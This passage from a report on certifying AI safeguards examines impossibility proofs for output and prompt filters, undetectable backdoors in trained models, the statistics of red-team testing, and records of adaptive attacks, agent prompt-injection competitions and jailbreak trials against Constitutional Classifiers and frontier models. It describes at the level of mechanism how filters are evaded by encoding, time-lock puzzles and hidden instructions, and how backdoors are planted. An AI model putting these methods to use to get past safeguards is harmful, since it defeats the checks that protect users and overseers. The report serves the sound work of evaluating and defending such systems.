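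The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. But the problem is still hard when memory is limited. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that write and run programs. With limits on memory and running time, the question of whether such an agent will run a dangerous program is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. Franco and Gershenson conclude that certification can provide only imperfect safety. Still, a certifier does not have to judge every conceivable agent and can reject those it cannot analyse.

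Glukhov and colleagues also prove that when outputs are limited in length, a filter that checks only the output must either forbid everything or permit everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that a coded text is as forbidden as the original if the recipient can decode it. For example, a fraudster could ask the claims assistant for a customer's record with every letter moved three places along the alphabet. A filter that looks for names and addresses would not find them in the reply. The filter has no information about which codes the recipient has, so any harmless-looking reply could be a forbidden one in code.

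These assumptions are hard to meet. Language models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, and an attacker may not know which outputs the filter permits. The proof also does not cover a filter that reads both the fraudster's email and the reply, though such a filter would still have difficulty predicting what coded instructions do.

None of these results establishes how often a filter will be wrong. Amer and colleagues stress that a filter could misjudge infinitely many possible outputs and still be accurate in ordinary use. They recommend that a policy state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a certain output. They also show that a monitor able to stop individual actions may exactly enforce a policy that a text filter cannot. At the insurer, a monitor could block every payment above €200 without interpreting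 the email that led to it.

### Filters with too little computing time

A filter that is possible in principle may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect, since speed is the usual reason for using a separate filter. The filter must accept ordinary prompts with high probability, so one that refuses everything does not count.

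The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until the reader has carried out a set amount of computation. Here, the reader must square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Using more machines does not speed this up, but anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. An attacker can therefore create a puzzle quickly and encrypt a harmful request with its solution.

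The encrypted request looks like random digits. The attacker uses these digits in place of the random choices a text generator makes when picking words, and the result reads like an ordinary prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

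The theorem establishes that such a model exists if time-lock puzzles are possible and ordinary prompts are varied enough. It does not show that every model behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues admit that theirs is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum software that had once seemed theoretical. That precedent is a reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence about any model on sale.

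They also prove results against more powerful prompt filters, but these proofs require the model to share a secret with the attacker or to have a secret key whose public counterpart the attacker uses. Their theorem on output filters needs both a model and a measure of harm that are specially constructed. Together, these results mean that a certifier cannot approve a filter as safe for every model. This matters most when the certifier does not trust whoever trained the model.

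### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study an untrustworthy trainer. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, reverse the decision. It can then sell applicants the secret of how to make that change.

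In their first construction, the trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature in the input reverses the model's answer. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. The method works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction does not try to hide the check from someone who reads the model's code.

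The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the training data and all the model's learned numbers. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. For one type, they assume that some geometric problems about lattices, which also underlie newer forms of encryption, are hard to solve. For another, they assume that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the work to networks rewritten to conceal how they operate, and presents backdoor schemes for language models.

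These results create a problem for any laboratory that certifies robustness. Even if a training method, used honestly, produces models that no small change to an input can fool, an undetectable backdoor in the method would let a dishonest trainer supply a model that can be fooled this way on every input. No efficient test would distinguish it from an honestly trained one. The laboratory therefore needs evidence about the training as well as the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that trainers could prove cryptographically that they followed the agreed method, but someone would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training.

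Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the answers can neutralise a backdoor if the change that triggers it is small compared with the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes a method that removes every backdoor from a model if the correct answers are close to a mathematically regular kind of function. Practical tasks may not meet this condition.

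### The attacker's costs

A system can have flaws and still be too expensive to attack. *The worst truism in information security*, an essay by a practitioner, criticises the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. It argues that defenders win when an attack costs more than it gains. They can achieve this without removing any vulnerabilities, by restricting what each part of a system may reach or by monitoring it so closely that any mistake could expose the attacker. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev similarly describes the goal as making new exploits too expensive for attackers to find.

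On this view, a certificate can be valuable without guaranteeing perfect security. Suppose a working invoice attack costs €20,000 to develop and each false payment brings in €200. A fraudster needs a hundred payments to break even, so if the insurer's monitoring stops him after ten, he loses €18,000. But if a dozen insurers use the same model and the attack works ten times on each, he collects €24,000 and makes a profit. A certificate based on the cost of attacking one insurer would then be misleading, even though that insurer's assistant had not changed.

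Cost estimates can also be wrong. *The worst truism in information security* warns that defenders who underestimate an attacker's resources may convince themselves, by apparently rigorous reasoning, that a weak system is strong enough. It recommends using red teams to measure how hard an attack is instead of guessing. Some attackers, such as hostile states, may not care about profit.

One cheap, successful attack refutes a claim about cost. A successful attack also refutes a claim that a safeguard is sufficient against that kind of attack, and Herley emphasises that his argument does not affect proofs of sufficiency. His example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line. It is provably secure if a certain computation is too hard for attackers, and nobody has to claim that it is the only way to share a key. A successful attack can reveal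 that the assumption about attackers is wrong.

Such a proof covers a mathematical model of the system, and the real system may differ. Herley and van Oorschot describe how researchers broke a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that already had a security proof. The model had left out how real SSH programs reported errors, which revealed information about the encrypted text. A proof that the claims assistant cannot pay more than €200 would likewise hold only if every payment passed through the code that enforces the limit.

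## How much a run of failed attacks shows, in numbers

A certifier who has no proof that the claims assistant resists fraudulent invoices can still use the number of failed attacks to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often such attacks succeed. The limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as the tester's, so the method works much better for accidents than for deliberate attackers.

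### The limit after a run of failures

If each attack independently succeeds with the same probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

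If a tester sends the claims assistant 3,000 fraudulent invoices and it pays none of them, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, fraudsters who made ten million similar attempts would collect about 10,000 payments. The 10,000 failed invoices in the earlier example lower the limit to 0.03%, which would still mean 3,000 payments. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires about three million failed attacks, and about ten of the ten million attempts could still succeed.

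The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. 95% confidence means that a tester who always uses this method will set the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. For 99% confidence in the same limit, the tester needs about 50% more attacks.

To calculate a probability for this particular assistant, the tester also needs an assumption, made before the test, about how often attacks succeed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) do this calculation for software failures in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, starting from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate. They find that after any period without a failure, the software has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 failed attacks there is about an even chance that at least one of the next 3,000 will succeed.

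### Why an opponent breaks the calculation

The formula requires independent tests. Suppose the tester writes thirty basic tricks and has a program reword each one a hundred times. If all the versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the 3,000 invoices count as only thirty trials, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

The limit also holds only if future attacks come from the same source as the tests. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the invoices the tester's program writes contains a wording that always works. A test with 3,000 invoices has a 74% chance of missing it. The tester then reports that at most 0.1% of attacks succeed, which is correct for her invoices, since their true rate is 0.01%. But a fraudster who finds the wording will put it in every invoice, and his success rate will be 100%.

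With 30,000 invoices, the chance of missing the wording falls to 5%. A larger test helps only against wordings that the tester's program can produce. The fraudster can also learn from each refusal and change his next attempt, as attackers do in real campaigns, so his attempts are not independent.

### Certification by random sampling

A random sample of ordinary customers' emails is a fair guide to later emails, because these customers do not search for the assistant's mistakes. Some proposals for certifying AI rely on this kind of sampling. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, present an audit catalogue from the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz. It covers low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. They explain that supervised learning methods usually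 assume that the training data and the future data are independent samples from the same unchanging process.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, three members of the same group, proposed making random sampling the core of conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, which was then a draft. They would require a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw random cases from. The maker would derive minimum performance requirements from the acceptable residual risk, then test the system on independently drawn cases. They compare an AI system to a vegetable knife, which might fail at a different rate in a commercial kitchen or in China than in the private European kitchens where it was tested.

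Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about the test cases can leak into training and invalidate the result. Published collections of jailbreaks have the same weakness. Once a maker has trained its model to refuse everything in a collection, a perfect score on that collection is poor evidence that the model will refuse other jailbreaks.

They consider protection against malicious attacks important but secondary to this statistical testing, which is a sensible order for safety. The insurer could draw a thousand honest claims at random from last year's emails to estimate how often the assistant pays the wrong amount, but it cannot randomly sample next year's frauds.

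*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for aviation, considers a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The applicant lists the conditions the system will meet, such as weather, light and traffic, and how often it expects each. It then tests the network on images from separate flights, ideally collected by an independent party. The proposal explicitly excludes attacks that use altered images, on the assumption that no adversary could systematically change large parts of what a camera sees in open airspace, but the supplier of the claims assistant cannot make that assumption.

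### What aircraft engineers could not test

Even without attackers, testing alone cannot confirm very low failure rates. Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini call this requirement reasonable because it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But an engineer with no other evidence would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have a 50% chance that an airliner's software will run for another billion hours without failing.

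Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. An engineer testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

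Engineers had hoped to shorten the tests with reliability-growth models, which predict a program's reliability from the failures that testers have already found and repaired. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

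Returns from testing diminish because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and testers remove them. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time rose almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

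A supplier's good record adds less confidence than one might expect. If all ten of its earlier products met a requirement, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will meet it too. A long failure-free test raises that probability, but not by much.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft software in one way, because testers can run many copies quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the test for the aircraft requirement would take 16 days instead of a million years. The claims assistant receives emails more often than that, but testing it on three million emails would be limited by cost and would not take centuries.

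When tests become easier to run, errors in judging their results matter more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts remained about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result is correct. The oracle for the claims assistant would have to recognise a customer's record even if the assistant had disguised it in code. If the oracle recognised only half of the successful attacks, 3,000 recorded failures would give a limit of 0.2%, twice the original figure.

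Some engineers object to putting a probability on design faults because they think it wastes effort and encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty does not disappear when nobody measures it, and that calculating a probability can show how little evidence supports a claim. They would state both the claimed failure rate and the degree of confidence in it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

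### Attackers and defenders searching for the same flaws

Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, applies the reliability-growth argument to security. He assumes that a given flaw escapes *t* hours of random testing with probability e^(−*Et*), where *E* is higher for flaws that are easier to find. He then adds up the many flaws in a large program, which have different values of *E*, and finds that the failure rate after a long test of *t* hours is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Halving the risk therefore requires twice as much testing, as with the 3/*n* limit.

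Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, so anything that makes the search harder slows both. Suppose a maker hides its source code and every flaw then takes seven times as long to find, so that one a tester would have found in 42 minutes takes nearly five hours. Testers leave more flaws for attackers to find, but attackers also work more slowly, and in Anderson's model the two effects cancel out. But the maker gains if its own testers can read the code and attackers cannot. A laboratory should therefore ask for inside access to the claims assistant, including its instructions and filters.

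The model also makes the attacker's advantage described in *Why Information Security is Hard* more precise. If a system has a million flaws that would each take a billion hours to find, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw.

Real software may sometimes resemble this example. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* examined two operating systems with long records, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found that flaws declined much more slowly than an earlier study had measured. Many rare flaws would produce that pattern, but so could other causes.

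The model assumes random testing, but testers have their own habits and skills. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, until a second person quickly finds several bugs. Two laboratories with 1,500 attacks each may therefore learn more than one laboratory with 3,000. The model also assumes that the maker fixes every flaw testers find, but an old study of IBM mainframes found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time users reported them.

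### Estimating what the tests have not found

The 3/*n* limit uses only the number of failed attacks. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, wants testers to use more of what they observe. He had met a company that sold a tool for fuzzing, which tests a program automatically by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Certifiers could use the tool to assess medical devices, but their scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

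Böhme borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In one study, 102 researchers collected 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest and identified 6,144 species, but presumably missed others. In software, a "species" can be any distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code or a type of crash.

The Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next test will reveal a new species as *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in *n* tests. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably many more to find. When no attack has yet succeeded, a first success would be a new species, so its probability cannot exceed the probability of finding any new species.

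Suppose the tester sorts the claims assistant's 3,000 responses by type, such as refusing, asking for a receipt or forwarding the email to a clerk. If twelve types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attack will produce a new type is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. This is a looser limit than the 0.1% from counting failures, and it has its own margin of error. But it is useful because it shows that the assistant is still producing new types of response, which is a reason to continue testing.

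The tester can also estimate how much a longer test would help. If *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen types is *f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). After *m* more tests, the expected chance of finding a new type is (*f*₁/*n*) × (*nf*₀/(*nf*₀ + *f*₁))^(*m*+1). With twelve types seen once and six seen twice, the tester would expect another 3,000 attacks to reduce the chance from 0.4% to about 0.15%. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares the Good-Turing estimator with simpler estimates based on how recently a fuzzer found something new, and finds the simpler ones unreliable.

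Böhme says these estimators do not assume that a program behaves similarly on similar inputs. He is replying to a common objection that an engineer can test a few critical points on a bridge and draw conclusions about the whole, but a program may behave correctly on one input and fail on a very similar one. He accepts that anyone can construct a program with a branch so rare that sampling would never find it, but says that typical programs are not like this. His reply does not cover a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, which would have such a branch.

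Böhme gives several conditions for the estimate to be valid:

- The test must recognise a flaw when an input triggers it.
- The fuzzer must be able to generate the dangerous input. One that cannot simulate a low battery will not find a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low.
- Earlier results must not steer later tests, unless the tester corrects for this. Many efficient fuzzers do steer their tests in this way.
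- The attacker must have no better tools or greater resources than the tester.

Testers of language models must also decide what counts as a new type of response. A tester who sorts responses into finer categories will find more types that appear only once, and will therefore report a higher risk for the same assistant. A certification scheme would have to specify the categories as well as the acceptable risk.

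### Forecasting rare failures

A language model can answer the same email differently each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that have not yet occurred. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. The highest measured probability in a sample of queries tends to rise predictably as the sample grows. Suppose the strongest of 100 attack emails works one time in 10⁶ and the strongest of 1,000 works one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the sample, the strongest of 10,000 emails will work about one time in 460, and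 the strongest of 100,000 about one time in 60.

The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). It assumes that log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b* for large *n*, where *Q* is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. It fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger *n*. This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations.

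To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts for two Claude models and their base versions from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer instead of any harmful answer.

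The forecast for the strongest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a certificate, because they make the system look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

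In a smaller experiment that came closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether any contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the strongest query would work in more than half of attempts.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which can be high even if no single query works often. If a fraudster's best email persuades the claims assistant to pay one time in 10,000, he has a 63% chance of at least one payment after sending it 10,000 times. A tester who sent each email once would almost certainly have recorded that one as a failed attack.

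The method has limits that matter for certification. The forecast depends on ten scores, so a few unusual queries can change it a lot, and a small test may not include any of the really dangerous kinds. The experiments covered deployments less than a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries. Above all, the test queries and the deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, but they did not test the forecasts in that case.

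*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study it before release. It measures how many model runs each method needs, how realistic and varied the examples are, and how often the method produces the behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model's ordinary responses, keeps those that show the behaviour, and trains a copy of the model on them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million responses, this baseline needs about a million samples to find the first example. The benchmark keeps the distribution of responses fixed, so it does not cover cases where the distribution changes, such as when a fraudster keeps changing his emails.

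## Attack trials on defended AI systems

A certifier can pay people to attack the claims assistant as a persistent fraudster would. In an attack trial, testers try to defeat a defended system and adjust their approach according to how it responds. Several defences have stopped nearly every attack in an early trial but hardly any in a later one. The defence was usually unchanged, but the later attackers knew more about it or worked harder.

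### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first met this problem with defences meant to protect image classifiers from slightly altered pictures. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. Anish Athalye and colleagues circumvented more defences in 2018, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke others in 2020. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences during this period.

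One approach that did hold up was to search during training for the most damaging changes to the program's inputs and teach the program to withstand them. This protected it only against the kinds of change developers had searched for.

Attacks on image classifiers were easy to automate. Automated attacks on language models are slower, and skilled people often do better. One well-known attack program sends the model 256,000 queries to produce a string of about twenty word fragments. Partly for this reason, many developers test their defences on fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or run a generic attack program with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier.

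### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Approach | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success for both |
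| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

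MetaSecAlign's developers reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for AI agents. An adaptive attack later succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. A certifier could still correctly state that the defence stopped 98% of the attacks in the developers' test, but an insurer would be badly wrong to read this as protection against 98% of fraudsters.

Attackers who knew nothing about the design of the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing the design raised their success rate by only 19 percentage points, to 95%. A supplier that keeps its filters secret from the laboratory may therefore gain little protection.

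Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because a success by any one of them counted, but a laboratory using only automated attacks would still have passed some systems that people could break.

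These tests did not measure the resources needed to defeat the defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers large computing resources, and some attacks also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A small-time fraudster might have neither. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and warn against comparing the success rates of different defences because they tested each one with a different procedure.

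### A public competition on AI agents

In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI hosted a larger competition. Its sponsors included several model makers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. An attempt could succeed, for example, by getting an agent to disclose another patient's medical records or make a forbidden purchase. The agents ran on 22 models, and the prizes came to $171,800. An automated judge scored each attempt, and experts could review its decision on appeal.

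More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read. The rate was 36.8% for hidden instructions meant to cause a prohibited action, which are the closest match to a fraudulent invoice sent to the claims assistant. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour that participants targeted.

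An average of 3.4% could still mislead a certifier, because it includes every attempt by people who were still learning. The organisers later selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, they produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, they produced close to 100% on most models, including some that had not been in the competition. An attacker who can reuse earlier successful attacks is therefore far more dangerous than the average participant.

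The competition used simulated tools and its models date from early 2025, so these rates do not describe products now on sale. A certifier in April 2025 could have reported that none of the 22 models withstood a month of attacks by a motivated crowd.

### One defence through successive trials

Anthropic has published several trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, including the ones that went badly. The classifiers are filters that check users' messages and the model's replies, and block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate many examples of each, and train the filters on those examples.

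Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first trial, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Anyone who found a method worth more than $15,000 elsewhere had a reason not to report it.

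A certifier could then have said that 183 people had reported no universal jailbreak of the prototype in the time and for the reward offered. That statement would not have covered partial jailbreaks. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic developed an improved version, which the statement would not have covered either. Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts and found that the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 of the prompts still worked.

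In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its filters for a week, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. If the challenge had closed after five days, a certifier would have recorded that nobody had succeeded on all eight questions.

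That single success showed that the filters did not stop all universal jailbreaks, but it was still possible to claim that a crowd had needed thousands of hours to find one. Anthropic points out that two features of the challenge made the attackers' work easier. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses.

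The result also depended on the grader. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic later estimated that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the method of the same name, includes instructions for a grader to count how many topics from a marking scheme an answer covers and compare that count with a threshold. With a lower threshold, more of the same chats would count as jailbreaks.

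Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the defence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This partly meets Willison's objection. The new versions read each reply together with the user's request, which makes it harder to hide a forbidden answer in code.

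| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, with a stronger one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | None in the programme, but outside experts found some |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

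Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so it did not achieve this result by refusing nearly everything.

This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures. The time taken to find vulnerabilities does not show a clear improvement over the previous version either. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, while those in the previous version, which had a low-compute filter and a stronger one, took 33 hours on average.

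After 569,000 attempts, participants in the paid programme had found no attack on that version that answered all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that expert testers outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The outside experts' results matter most for certification, because a certifier who saw only the programme's results could truthfully have reported that its participants failed but would have been wrong to say that experts would fail too.

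These researchers all work at Anthropic, which chose the questions and defined success. Outside organisations, including AISI, also attacked various versions of the defence. For the production version, the evidence supports the claim that paid testers did not find a universal jailbreak, as Cunningham and colleagues defined it, in about 1,700 hours of testing.

### How long experts need

When every system eventually fails, a pass-or-fail test cannot show which is harder to break. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI therefore also records how long each system takes to break. In its tests of safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one, using a publicly known weakness.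 Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and an expert had the same chance of success in every hour of work, the chance that the search would take at least *r* times as long on the newer system as on the older one would be 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 40, that is about 2.4%. This calculation assumes that AISI did not choose these two tests because they differed so much.

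A single search is a poor guide to the average search time. Under the same assumption of a constant chance of success, one seven-hour search is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of between about 2 and 280 hours. One such test is therefore not enough to certify that a system will resist attack for seven hours.

The time a jailbreak takes also varies with the maker and the type of request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team put it at about 30 minutes for some makers' latest models and about five hours for others. He attributed the longer times to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. On the same model, jailbreaks for requests outside those areas could take about 10 minutes. A good result on requests about biological weapons is therefore not evidence that a model will resist requests for fraudulent invoices.

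Experts have continued to break newer systems within hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes how AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test of GPT-5.5. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to that model's launch, some within hours.

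The nonprofit FAR.AI got a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in that family. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes trying 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of publicly documented techniques on each of four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI concludes that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

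Both findings about GPT-5.6 can be correct. FAR.AI used known techniques, while AISI's experts had extensive inside knowledge of the defences and tested pre-launch versions, which OpenAI may since have fixed. But the $14,200 figure applies only to FAR.AI's search method. An attacker with a better method might spend much less, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its next model after GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. This is good evidence that Astra handles those attacks better, but on its own it is little evidence of how long an expert with a new attack would need to succeed.

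### What changes the effort

The effort needed to break a system depends on the attackers' skill as well as on the system. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. A laboratory with less experienced testers would therefore report longer times, making the same product look safer.

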